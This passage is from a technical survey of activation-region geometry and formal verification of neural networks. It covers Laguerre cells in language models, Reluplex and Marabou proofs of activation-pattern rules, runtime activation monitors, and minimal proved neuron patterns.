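Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, return to regions with exact boundaries. They begin at a language model's last layer, which gives each token j in the vocabulary a score of Wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h is the final activation vector. The highest-scoring token is the model's top prediction. Each token therefore has a cell, the set of vectors for which it wins, and each cell is convex with flat sides. Expanding the square shows that

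‖h − Wⱼ/2‖² − (bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4) = ‖h‖² − (Wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

so the token with the highest score is also the one with the smallest value on the left. That value is the squared distance from h to a centre at Wⱼ/2, minus a weight that belongs to the token. Mathematicians call this kind of division a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells. The boundaries are exact, but the meaning comes from the definition, since an activation belongs to the concept "dog" whenever "dog" would be the top prediction. They trained simple classifiers to separate animal words from plant words to test this idea. In the language model Phi-2, representing words by their cells gave an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two other representations. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the other representations had a lower error rate than cells,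 8.7% compared with 10.8%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

Ma and Wolfinger also use the weights to look for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". Their score is positive when the first token would beat the second at the second token's centre. They describe this as one cell containing the other, but the cells of a diagram can't overlap, so the score measures dominance at one point. After adjusting the score against random words, they identified 59% to 88% of the expected relations in Phi-2. In a much smaller model, the range was 45% to 92%, and the lowest result was worse than the random baseline.

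To extend the cells to earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger suppose that a token's activation receives nothing further from the other tokens. Attention then becomes a linear operation, and with ReLUs, the rest of the network divides activation space into linear regions. Most language models use smooth activation functions instead, so they replace these, in theory, with ReLU networks that match them closely on a given data set. They label each linear region with the token that the remaining layers would predict.

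However, a linear region may need more than one label, because the top prediction can change inside it, as it did between the classes that scored 2s and s + 3. Strictly, the label belongs to an individual activation, or to the part of the region that leads to one token's cell.

The practical method, called the Geometric Lens, finds the label by running the remaining layers with attention to other tokens switched off. Ma and Wolfinger tested it on prompts that mention two irrelevant cities before asking about a third. One prompt describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks for the city that contains the Louvre. Phi-2 answered correctly at most 1% of the time. They applied the lens at layer 20 because correct answers had appeared around there in an earlier example about the capital of France. It recovered the right city in 56% of prompts about Paris, 31%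 about London and 49% about Berlin. Patchscopes, which decodes an activation by inserting it into a separate prompt, had success rates of 55%, 25% and 13%.

These results suggest that the right city can be recovered from the middle layers even when the model's final answer is wrong. They don't show that activation patterns carry the information, because the Geometric Lens never needs to identify which neurons are on. The lens also reads out what the model would predict without further context, whereas the real model keeps drawing on the other tokens. Ma and Wolfinger leave steering the model through these regions to future work.

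## Can an activation pattern be proved to determine the output?

Black and colleagues worked out what a group of regions had in common by looking at examples, but people can disagree about what the examples show. A link between a group of regions and the network's output is easier to settle because a verifier can prove it. The proof requires a precise definition of the group, such as a partial activation pattern, which fixes some neurons and leaves the rest free.

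In the three-neuron network, for example, the output f is above zero whenever h1 is on. Four complete patterns have h1 on, and their outputs are 2·x1, x1 + 3, x1 + x2 and x2 + 3. Each is positive throughout its own region. So h1 being on guarantees a positive output across half of the plane, and the proof doesn't depend on a box around any particular input.

### Mining a rule and then proving it

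A network with n neurons has 3ⁿ partial patterns, since each neuron can be on, off or free, so nobody can test them all. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) use data to guess patterns and then check them with a solver. They run the network on a large set of inputs and record which neurons in one layer are on and whether the output has some property, such as a particular predicted class. They then train a decision tree to predict the property from the neuron states. Each internal node tests one neuron, so each path from the root to a leaf is a partial activation pattern. They keep the paths on which every recorded input has the property and rank them by support, the number of recorded inputs that follow the pattern.

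At this stage the rule is only a guess that fits the data. To prove it for every possible input, Reluplex searches for an input that follows the pattern but lacks the property.

The three-neuron network shows how a guess can fail. Suppose the property is that f is at most 6, and the recorded inputs are (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first two turn on both h1 and h2, and give outputs of 2 and 4. Each of the other two turns on only one of these neurons and gives 10. A tree would therefore produce the rule "if h1 and h2 are on, f is at most 6". The solver can refute this with (4, 0), where both neurons are on and f is 7. The two recorded inputs that support the rule also have h3 off. If the rule requires this too, then f = 2·x1 and x1 is at most 3, so the new rule is true.

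Gopinath and colleagues repair failed rules in the same way, by also fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. If the solver still can't prove the rule, they fix the whole layer to the states that one supporting input produces. If that fails too, they discard the rule. Each repair makes a proof more likely but shrinks the set of inputs the rule covers.

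The choice of neurons also affects the shape of that set. If a pattern fixes a neuron only when it also fixes every earlier neuron that feeds into it, the inputs that match the pattern form a single convex region, which is easy to describe but often tiny. Gopinath and colleagues found 22 such patterns in a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons. They started from one image's complete pattern and dropped neurons for as long as the proof held. Ten of the 22 matched no more than 12 images each. A pattern in a single later layer leaves the earlier neurons free, so it can cover many convex regions at once. One that fixed six neurons in the seventh layer matched 5,145 images.

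### Rules inside an aircraft network

The most thorough test of this method used one of the 45 collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex experiments. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and chooses among five advisories. Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 inputs for it, and learning all the trees took four and a half minutes.

Gopinath and colleagues' most useful rule linked a pattern in the fifth layer to the advisory "clear of conflict". More than a quarter of the inputs, 109,417, followed the mined pattern. The solver could prove the rule only after repairs that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons as on or off. The paper doesn't report how many inputs follow the repaired pattern, so the proved rule may cover fewer inputs than the mined one. The team also derived 3,600 narrower rules from this rule, each covering one convex region, and proved all of them in about a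 minute each.

A proved rule can serve as an intermediate step in a longer proof. To show that every input in some region A leads to "clear of conflict", the solver can first show that every input in A produces the fifth-layer pattern, then that every input with this pattern leads to that advisory. The first step involves only the early layers. For one property, this cut the time from 31 minutes to 7. Two other properties were harder because the pattern matched only some of the recorded inputs in A (5,276 of 7,618 in one case), so Gopinath and colleagues divided A into many parts and checked them in parallel. Reluplex had failed to prove one of these properties in 12 hours. With the pattern, the first stage took an hour and the longest job in the second took 2 hours 10 minutes, though the total computation across the parallel jobs may have been much greater.

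The patterns also led to properties that people can read. Gopinath and colleagues took an input that followed a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" and let its values vary one at a time, as long as the values still fixed guaranteed the pattern. With the distance and the two angles fixed, the advisory stayed "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this property of the network was valid and new. It is readable because the network has only a few inputs, each with a name. It describes how the advisory depends on the inputs but doesn't explain what the second-layer neurons compute.

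Some uses of these rules don't need a proof. In a more accurate digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues mined patterns in a layer of 4,608 neurons and kept those that were at least 98% accurate on separate images. When an image matched one of these patterns, the program skipped the later layers and returned the answer. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### Prophecy and its first trial on a vision-language model

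*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a tool. It can mine rules about neuron values, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02", as well as on/off states, and it checks the rules with the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

Prophecy's proof is narrower than the rule. Prophecy finds the training inputs that follow the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each network input and of each neuron in the chosen layer. Marabou then searches only within those limits, so the proof doesn't cover inputs that follow the rule but lie outside them. If the first attempt fails, Prophecy restricts the layer to the values from one training input, and if that fails, it restricts the network's inputs to that training input. The last attempt always succeeds, because it checks a single input whose output is already known. Users of a "proved" rule therefore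 need to know which attempt succeeded.

In a small digit classifier, the first attempt to prove a rule succeeded in 15 seconds. The rule, for the digit 5, set 12 limits on neuron values, matched 78% of the test images of a 5, and made no mistakes on the test set. A rule for the digit 2, which used neurons' on/off states, matched 18% of the 2s, and about 5% of the test images that followed it were not correctly classified 2s. For this rule, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits as outputs and ran out of time on the remaining three.

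Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to captions. CLIP had sorted 5,173 photographs into cars and trucks with 98% accuracy. The researchers took 400 of its correct answers and 97 wrong ones, recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each image, and extracted rules to predict whether CLIP would be right. They did not try to prove these rules but considered them promising.

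The test results don't support that optimism. Every rule was perfectly precise on the training images. On the test images, CLIP had correctly classified 67.0% of those that followed the "correct" rule. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so picking images at random would have given 67.1%. Of the 11 test images that followed the rule for wrong answers, CLIP had misclassified 4, or 36%, against 33% for random picking. The number of activations per photograph was more than 700 times the number of training photographs, so a tree could easily find conditions that separated the training images by chance. A second set of rules, which also had to tell cars from trucks, did better than chance at identifying correctly classified cars and trucks, but its rules for errors matched only 12 test images in total.

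### One pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) wanted to prove something about a whole class of images, which local robustness can't do. In their example, at least one pixel in a test image of a 1 differs by 0.53 from the nearest training image, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 is enough to make the network read it as an 8. A box around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the altered image that the network reads as an 8.

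Their alternative is to look for a pattern that the images of a class share. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the class's training images that turn it on. With a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, the neuron is

- on in the pattern if the share is at least δ,
- off in the pattern if the share is at most 1 − δ,
- free otherwise.

At δ = 1, the pattern includes only the neurons that have the same state for every training image of the class. Lowering δ adds neurons that are nearly constant, so fewer inputs follow the pattern.

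The share of points that follow the pattern can fall well below δ. In an example by Geng and colleagues, a six-neuron network has ten training points in one class. Seven of the points produce the same states, two differ from those seven only in the first neuron, and one differs only in the sixth. At δ = 1, the first and sixth neurons are free and all ten points follow the pattern. At δ = 0.8, both neurons become fixed, because each has its usual state for at least eight points. But only seven points have the usual state for both, so only seven follow the pattern. With hundreds of neurons, small exceptions like these add up. The table shows how many test images follow their own digit's pattern, and how many times an image follows another digit's pattern.

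| δ | Zeros (of 980) | Ones (of 1,135) | Fives (of 892) | All digits (of 10,000) | Matches to another digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 1,124 | 874 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 959 | 677 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 456 | 226 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 126 | 24 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.90, each fixed neuron has its expected state for at least 90% of the training zeros, but only 11% of the test zeros have all the expected states. Geng and colleagues define a relaxed pattern as one that at least a fraction δ of the class follows, and acknowledge that counting neurons separately finds such a pattern only approximately.

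### Three properties to prove

Giving Marabou a pattern takes little extra work. For each neuron in the pattern, Geng and colleagues replace the ReLU condition with the linear constraints that a verifier adds when it splits on that neuron. This fixes many neurons as active or inactive in advance, which leaves Marabou much less to search.

The first property, pattern robustness, requires the network to assign class i to every input that follows the pattern for class i. The second applies the same requirement only to inputs that also lie in an ε-ball around a given image, meaning that no pixel differs from that image by more than ε. The third property, non-ambiguity, requires that no input follow the patterns of two different classes.

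They tested the first two properties for the digit 1, using the training image that a change of 0.2 could turn into an 8. For each of the nine other digits, Marabou searched for up to ten minutes for an input that the network would classify as that digit instead of a 1.

| Inputs covered | Digits ruled out | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of the image | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within 0.2, following the δ = 1.0 pattern | 2 | 4 | 3 |
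| Within 0.2, following the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any image following the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the main result. With no limit on distance, every possible image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for a 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow this pattern. Geng and colleagues believe this was the first specification for these digits to cover a substantial share of unseen images.

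At δ = 1.0, non-ambiguity failed for every pair of digits, because they could construct inputs that followed both patterns. The network gives each input only one label, so two overlapping patterns can't both determine their own digit. At most one of the ten δ = 1.0 patterns could therefore have passed the first test. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap. Some pairs couldn't overlap because one pattern required a neuron to be on that the other required to be off, and they used Marabou to prove this for the rest. Non-ambiguity doesn't guarantee that a pattern determines its digit, since two patterns can be separate even if the network labels some inputs that follow them as other digits.

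### What the digit proof covers

The whole-space proof covers only the digit 1, and at least one other digit fails the same test. While checking an image of a 9 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou found an input that followed the δ = 0.99 pattern for a 9 but was classified as a 4. The input was within 0.3 of the image, but a counterexample at any distance would show that the pattern doesn't determine the label. For that network, the pattern for a 9 is therefore only a good statistical guide. Geng and colleagues report no whole-space results for the other eight digits.

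The proof also concerns the label the network assigns, which may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows their proved pattern for a 1 although its official label is 7. To a person it looks more like a 1, so the official label is probably wrong. In other cases the network could be wrong, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong label for every image that follows the pattern.

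They suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. This definition is too narrow in that it leaves out 176 of the test images. It may also be much too broad, because the proof shows that every array of pixel values that produces the pattern gets the label 1. That includes any arrays that look like noise to a person, which a definition of the digit would have to exclude.

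As a mechanistic claim, the result improves on most descriptions of a neural network because it has a stated scope and no error. But a pattern can guarantee an output without causing it. In the three-neuron network, h1 being on guarantees that f is above zero. At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 are both 1 and f is 2. Replacing h1 with zero lowers f to 1, which is still above zero because h2 is enough on its own.

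### A larger ball with fewer images in it

A verifier can handle much larger ε-balls if it checks only the inputs that follow a given pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images with known counterexamples from the 2021 verification competition. When the check was restricted to inputs that followed the δ = 0.99 pattern, Marabou proved all seven robust at ε = 0.05, the largest value the competition used, and six of them at ε = 0.3.

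They repeated the test on seven CIFAR-10 photographs with known counterexamples, using a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. No pattern existed at δ = 1.0, so they used lower thresholds. The table shows how many photographs Marabou completed a proof for.

| δ | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The middle figure for δ = 0.95 is too low. Marabou timed out at ε = 0.024 on two photographs for which it found proofs at ε = 0.12, and a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. These proofs are weaker than the ones for digits because they rule out only one wrong class per photograph instead of all nine.

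Geng and colleagues describe ε = 0.12 as ten times the verifiable bound, and calculate that it corresponds to an input space 10³⁰⁷² times larger. That figure is for the whole ball, but the proof covers only the part that follows the pattern. The rest of the ball is not safe, because they chose photographs that each had a known counterexample, and those counterexamples still exist outside the pattern. An attacker has no reason to follow the pattern, so these results offer no protection unless the system checks each input's neuron states and doesn't rely on the answer when they don't match.

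It is also unclear how many realistic photographs the smaller set contains. For digits, fewer than 8% of test images follow the pattern at δ = 0.90, and Geng and colleagues give no such figure for CIFAR-10. Even the photograph at the centre of the ball may not follow the pattern. If no input in the ball did, Marabou would find no counterexample, and the property would be true only because it covered no inputs. Showing that the central photograph follows the pattern would rule this out.

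These problems can remain hard even with many neurons fixed. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version of the verifier, includes activation-pattern queries among its benchmarks. In one set of seven, the new version found a solution to three and left four undecided after an hour, while the older version decided none.

### Watching for unfamiliar patterns

Checking whether a new input follows a pattern takes little extra computation, because the network computes all the neuron states anyway. Runtime monitors use this check without proving anything about the output. They store the patterns a network produced on its training data and warn when a new input produces an unfamiliar one.

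Such a warning is useful because networks can make high-confidence predictions on inputs they were never meant to handle. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) introduced the method in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, they run the training images through the network and record the on/off states of the neurons in a layer near the output. For each class, they store the patterns of all correctly classified images in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure in which looking up a pattern takes time proportional to the number of neurons. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor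 checks whether the image's pattern is stored for the predicted class.

An exact match is often too strict, so they also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The table shows the effect for a monitor on a 40-neuron layer of a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Distance allowed | Images that raise a warning | Share of warnings on misclassified images | Share of all errors caught |
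|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Allowing more distance makes each warning more reliable, but the monitor misses most errors. At a distance of 2, more than two-thirds of the warnings are still false alarms, and the monitor misses five out of six errors. On German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. At a distance of 3, the monitor raised a warning for 4.58% of images, and 54.5% of those were misclassified. These percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean 11 warnings, six of them for misclassified images.

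The monitor's one guarantee is that it raises a warning only when the pattern is absent from the stored set, whereas a detector trained by machine learning can be wrong about whether an input is unfamiliar. But the network can still be right when the pattern is unfamiliar or wrong when it is familiar.

Cheng tried such monitors on a model vehicle on a laboratory race track. Slight changes in lighting produced new patterns, which caused false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) fixes this with bound propagation. For each training image, the method finds which monitored neurons provably keep the same state under all changes up to a chosen size Δ. The monitor stores the states of those neurons and accepts any state for the others. Cheng proves that no input within Δ of a training image can raise a warning.

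In the race-track test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of cases. The monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before, though Cheng gives no detection rates. Some monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning.

The new guarantee means that the monitor gives no warning when a change within Δ to a training image makes the network misclassify it. The monitor is designed to detect unfamiliar conditions, which don't include deliberately altered copies of familiar images.

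Later monitors have moved away from storing exact patterns in decision diagrams. According to a 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, Olber and colleagues (2023) store the patterns as plain arrays and search them on a graphics processor. This gave state-of-the-art results at detecting inputs unlike the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups similar inputs by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor built into hardware for small devices, replaces individual neurons with eight summary measurements and encodes the trusted range of each as a short pattern. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), a second neural network reads the first one's activations. This takes 15 milliseconds per image, and a trained detector like this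 lacks the guarantee that a stored set provides.

Monitors and proofs can work together. The 2023 tutorial describes a monitor that records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer over the training data. A verifier tries to prove that no combination of values within those ranges can lead to an unsafe output. It analyses only the layers after the monitored one, which avoids the high-dimensional images and early layers that make perception networks hard to verify. The guarantee holds only while the neuron values stay within their ranges, which the monitor checks for every new image. A proved activation pattern could be used in the same way. For the digit 1, a system could check whether an image follows the δ = 0.99 pattern and, if it does, treat the network's label as proved. About one in six images of a 1 would have no such guarantee.

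## Do the neurons in a minimal proved pattern explain the decision?

The δ = 0.99 patterns that Geng and colleagues mined for handwritten digits are long. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, each fixes the states of more than 700 of a network's 1,024 neurons. A neuron enters such a pattern because it has the same state for nearly all training images of a class, whether or not the proof needs it. Some of the same researchers therefore tried to remove as many neurons from the patterns as possible while keeping the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025; first posted in 2024) argue in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that the remaining neurons show which parts of the network contribute to its robust predictions. They describe the result as "verified causal links between neurons and predictions". That would be a mechanistic claim, so it matters whether the proofs support it.

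### What makes a pattern minimal

Freeing a neuron lets more inputs follow the pattern, so it can only make the property harder to prove. A proved pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons would admit an input that the network assigns to another class. Minimal patterns can differ in size, so a network can have one with 25 neurons and another with 40. Finding the smallest could require checking 2ⁿ − 1 patterns for n neurons, so Geng and colleagues settle for any minimal one.

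Their most thorough algorithm, Coarsen, first proves the mined pattern with Marabou. It then frees the neurons one at a time, calling Marabou again after each. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, Coarsen fixes it again. One pass is enough, because a neuron that must stay fixed when many others are fixed must also stay fixed when fewer are.

StochCoarsen saves calls by freeing a random batch of neurons at once. Each neuron stays fixed with probability θ, so a sufficient set of s neurons stays entirely fixed with probability θˢ. Geng and colleagues set θ to e^(−1/s), which makes this probability 1/e, or about 37%. A higher θ would succeed more often but free fewer neurons each time. Since nobody knows s in advance, the algorithm can lower θ after a success and raise it after a failure.

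The third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, starts from adversarial examples. Suppose the mined pattern is (on, on, free, on), and an attack finds a misclassified input with the pattern (on, off, on, off). The patterns differ at the second and fourth neurons. Freeing both would make the misclassified input match the mined pattern, so at least one must stay fixed. The example doesn't determine which, so OptAdvPrune keeps both. It repeats this for many adversarial examples and calls Marabou only to check the combined result.

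### How much shorter the patterns become

Geng and colleagues tested the algorithms on a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and a digit classifier with four layers of 256. In the table, coverage is the share of the class's test cases that follow the pattern.

| Method | Cancer label 0: neurons | Calls | Coverage | Digit 0: neurons | Calls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
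| Mined pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.40% | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Coarsen's patterns for the digits 1 and 4 also covered more than 97% of test images, whereas Geng and colleagues found no test images in boxes that allowed each pixel to change by 0.2. This is a large improvement for verification. The percentages in the cancer result fit an increase from 35 to 41 of only 43 test cases, so that result is less precise than it looks. The paper also lists results for the other seven digits, but six of them exactly repeat Coarsen's figures for 0, 1 or 4, which suggests a copying error.

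The network can still misclassify an image that a pattern covers. The master's thesis *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining* (Xu, 2024) shows misclassified digits that follow the pattern mined for the wrong digit.

Coarsen's patterns may not be minimal, because Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes per call and kept the neuron when it ran out of time. The final pattern is still sufficient, but some of its 480 neurons may be there only because a proof without them would have taken more than five minutes. They don't report how often Marabou ran out of time.

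### Estimating the size of the region

Geng and colleagues estimate how much larger the proved region becomes by measuring a box inside the input space. They choose a training image near the middle of those that follow the pattern, then raise and lower one pixel at a time until the pattern breaks. Multiplying the resulting ranges gives the box's volume. For digit 0, the box was about 10⁸ times larger for Coarsen's pattern than for the mined one. That is an average increase of only 2.4% in the range of each of the 784 pixels.

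The box can also fit the region poorly. Because the method changes one pixel at a time, changing several pixels together may break the pattern well inside the box. For a diamond whose corners are 1 unit from its centre, the method would report an area of 4 when the true area is 2. It would underestimate the area of a long, thin diagonal region. Geng and colleagues also warn that starting from a corner of the region would strongly bias the result. These errors may not cancel in a comparison of two patterns, so test coverage is better evidence that the minimal patterns are more general.

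### Essential neurons that nothing depends on

Geng and colleagues' formula defines the essential neurons as the union of all minimal patterns, so a neuron is essential if it belongs to at least one of them. They also describe an essential neuron as one that "cannot be coarsened" in "any minimal" pattern, which could be misread as meaning that it belongs to every minimal pattern.

In the three-neuron network, the output is f = h1 + h2 − h3 and the property is f > 0. Suppose the mined pattern is (on, on, off), as it would be for the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1). As the previous section showed, h1 being on guarantees the property. h2 being on also guarantees it, because the output is then 2·x1, x1 + 3, x1 − x2 or 3 − x2, each of which is positive in the region where it applies.

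If Coarsen tries h1 first, it can free h1 because h2 is still fixed on. It then has to keep h2, because freeing both would admit inputs where every neuron is off and f is 0. Finally it frees h3, which leaves the pattern "h2 on". If it tries h2 first, it ends with "h1 on". Both patterns are minimal, so both neurons are essential under the formula, even though the proof needs only one of them to be fixed on. Someone who ran the algorithm once would report one neuron as the explanation without learning that a different order would have produced the other.

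The cancer results suggest that larger networks have such alternatives too. According to the published paper, OptAdvPrune's 61 neurons for label 0 include only 25 of Coarsen's 31, and Marabou proved the 61-neuron pattern on the first call. Coarsen's other six neurons are therefore unnecessary. Either a different minimal pattern leaves them out, or Coarsen kept them because of timeouts. The exact overlap is uncertain because the earlier version by Geng and colleagues gives the size of OptAdvPrune's pattern as 43 neurons in the text and 61 in a table.

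Many different sets of neurons are probably sufficient for digit 0 too, unless timeouts left Coarsen with far more neurons than it needed. StochCoarsen freed 219 of the 751 neurons in 33 calls, almost seven per call even if every call succeeded. If Coarsen's 480 neurons were the only sufficient set, freeing seven neurons at random from the mined pattern would avoid all 480 less than once in a thousand attempts.

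### Sufficient for a proof, but not responsible

Coarsen can even keep a neuron that lowers the output. Suppose the mined pattern comes from inputs such as (4, 0) and (5, 1), which turn on all three neurons. Whenever h3 is on, x1 is above 3, so h1 and h2 can't both be off, and f is always above 6. If Coarsen tries h1 and h2 first, it frees both and ends with the minimal pattern "h3 on". But h3 has a weight of −1 in the output, so replacing it with zero at (5, 0) raises the output from 8 to 10. The state of h3 guarantees a positive output because it implies that x1 is above 3, but all the positive contributions to the output come from h1 and h2.

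A free neuron is still part of the network, but the proof doesn't assume its state. For digit 0, Coarsen's pattern leaves 544 neurons free, and they may carry much of the information behind the decision. The proof doesn't cover what the remaining 480 neurons would do if those 544 were deleted. In a minimal circuit, by contrast, the selected parts must reproduce the behaviour after the others are replaced.

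Even if all 480 neurons were responsible for the decision, listing them would not explain much. They make up 47% of the network, and the list gives only an on/off state for each. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave interpreting individual neurons to future work. The 31-neuron cancer pattern is small enough to study by hand, but a reader would still have to work out what each neuron detects.

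### Estimated patterns in VGG-19

Geng and colleagues' evidence about interpretation comes from VGG-19, an image classifier far too large for Marabou to verify with these patterns. They ran OptAdvPrune on the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers but skipped the final check, so they proved nothing about this network. For the five classes they studied, this estimate removed only 4% to 18% of the neurons in the mined patterns. Reported test coverage fell for two classes, from 29.23% to 25.68% for acorn squash and from 33.84% to 23.07% for confectionery. Removing neurons from a pattern can't reduce its coverage, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

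Geng and colleagues then used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most affect a class score, based on the score's gradient at the last convolutional layer. They blocked every fully connected neuron outside the pattern and recomputed the map. The maps for the mined and estimated patterns looked nearly identical to the original, while those for patterns from other classes highlighted different areas. They call this "strong evidence" that the selected neurons may explain the model's robustness.

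The comparison of Grad-CAM maps is weak evidence that the algorithm selected the right neurons. The mined and estimated patterns share most of their neurons, so their maps should look alike. A pattern from another class may include many neurons that are off for the image, and these pass no gradient, so a different map is also unsurprising. A stricter test would compare the maps with those from random sets of neurons that are on for the same image. Grad-CAM shows which parts of the image the score is sensitive to, but it doesn't identify what any neuron represents.

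Another test used images that followed the patterns, with 100 adversarial versions of each. None of the misclassified versions followed the pattern of the original class. Checking the patterns is therefore promising as a warning system, but the attacks aimed only to change the label. An attacker who knew the patterns were being checked could also try to preserve them, and without a proof, this might succeed.

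### Testing the named neurons

Researchers would have to patch the neurons in a pattern to show that they are responsible for a decision. Patching an off neuron with zero changes nothing, so researchers would have to turn it on and choose its value.

In the three-neuron network, the property is easy to prove for every input with the pattern (on, on, off). Replacing h1 with zero leaves x1 − x2, and replacing h2 with zero leaves x1 + x2. Both are positive in that region, but replacing both neurons leaves zero. So the property holds as long as at least one of the two neurons is kept. This describes the mechanism better than either minimal pattern, and it explains why Coarsen could end with either neuron.

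In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar test on language models, without a verifier. Each question took two steps to answer. In one about *The Lion King*, the model had to identify Simba as the intermediate answer to reach the final answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one. Across three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

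With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so the rest of the model may contain more alternatives.

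Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the replacement value matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. But replacing them with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied. The model relied on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. The same problem could arise with mined patterns. If a neuron that is on for nearly every zero is also on for nearly every other digit, disabling it could damage the network without revealing anything specific to zeros.

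### Checking other orders and tolerances

Repeating Coarsen with different orders would show how much its answer depends on chance. A quicker way to find the neurons shared by every minimal pattern within the mined one is to free each neuron separately, keep the rest of the mined pattern fixed, and check the proof. If the proof fails, every minimal pattern includes that neuron; if it succeeds, at least one omits it. For cancer label 0, this would take 102 calls, the same number as one run of Coarsen. In the three-neuron network with the pattern (on, on, off), all of these proofs succeed, so no neuron is common to all minimal patterns.

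In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem in computer simulations of the fly nervous system. They look for sets of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all other neurons are silenced, and check the results statistically on new simulation settings. For walking, they confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was sufficient. One of their search methods found exactly this circuit in three of seven runs with different random seeds, and a circuit of the same size in five.

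Whether Mahdavi and colleagues counted a neuron as necessary depended on how much error they allowed. Removing one neuron from the walking circuit raised the error score from 0.017 to 0.912, and putting a different neuron in its place brought the score down to 0.078. The original neuron was therefore necessary under an error limit of 0.05, but either neuron would do under a limit of 0.10. Because of this, they report how many sufficient sets they find and which neurons recur in them. They also have a separate category for neurons that can be removed one at a time but not together, which describes h1 and h2 in the pattern (on, on, off).

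### Giving the neurons labels

Two more papers from Geng's group attach meanings to neurons, though neither uses a verifier. The first, *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), studied a DistilBERT language model trained to recognise emotions in tweets. The researchers chose neurons whose activations best separated one emotion from the others and combined them into rules. To label a rule, they masked words in a tweet until the rule no longer held. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", but in the first two layers it depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of".

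The last layer's rules classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model. As with REALM, similar accuracy doesn't show that the rules match the model, and masking a word tests what activates a rule, not how the model uses it.

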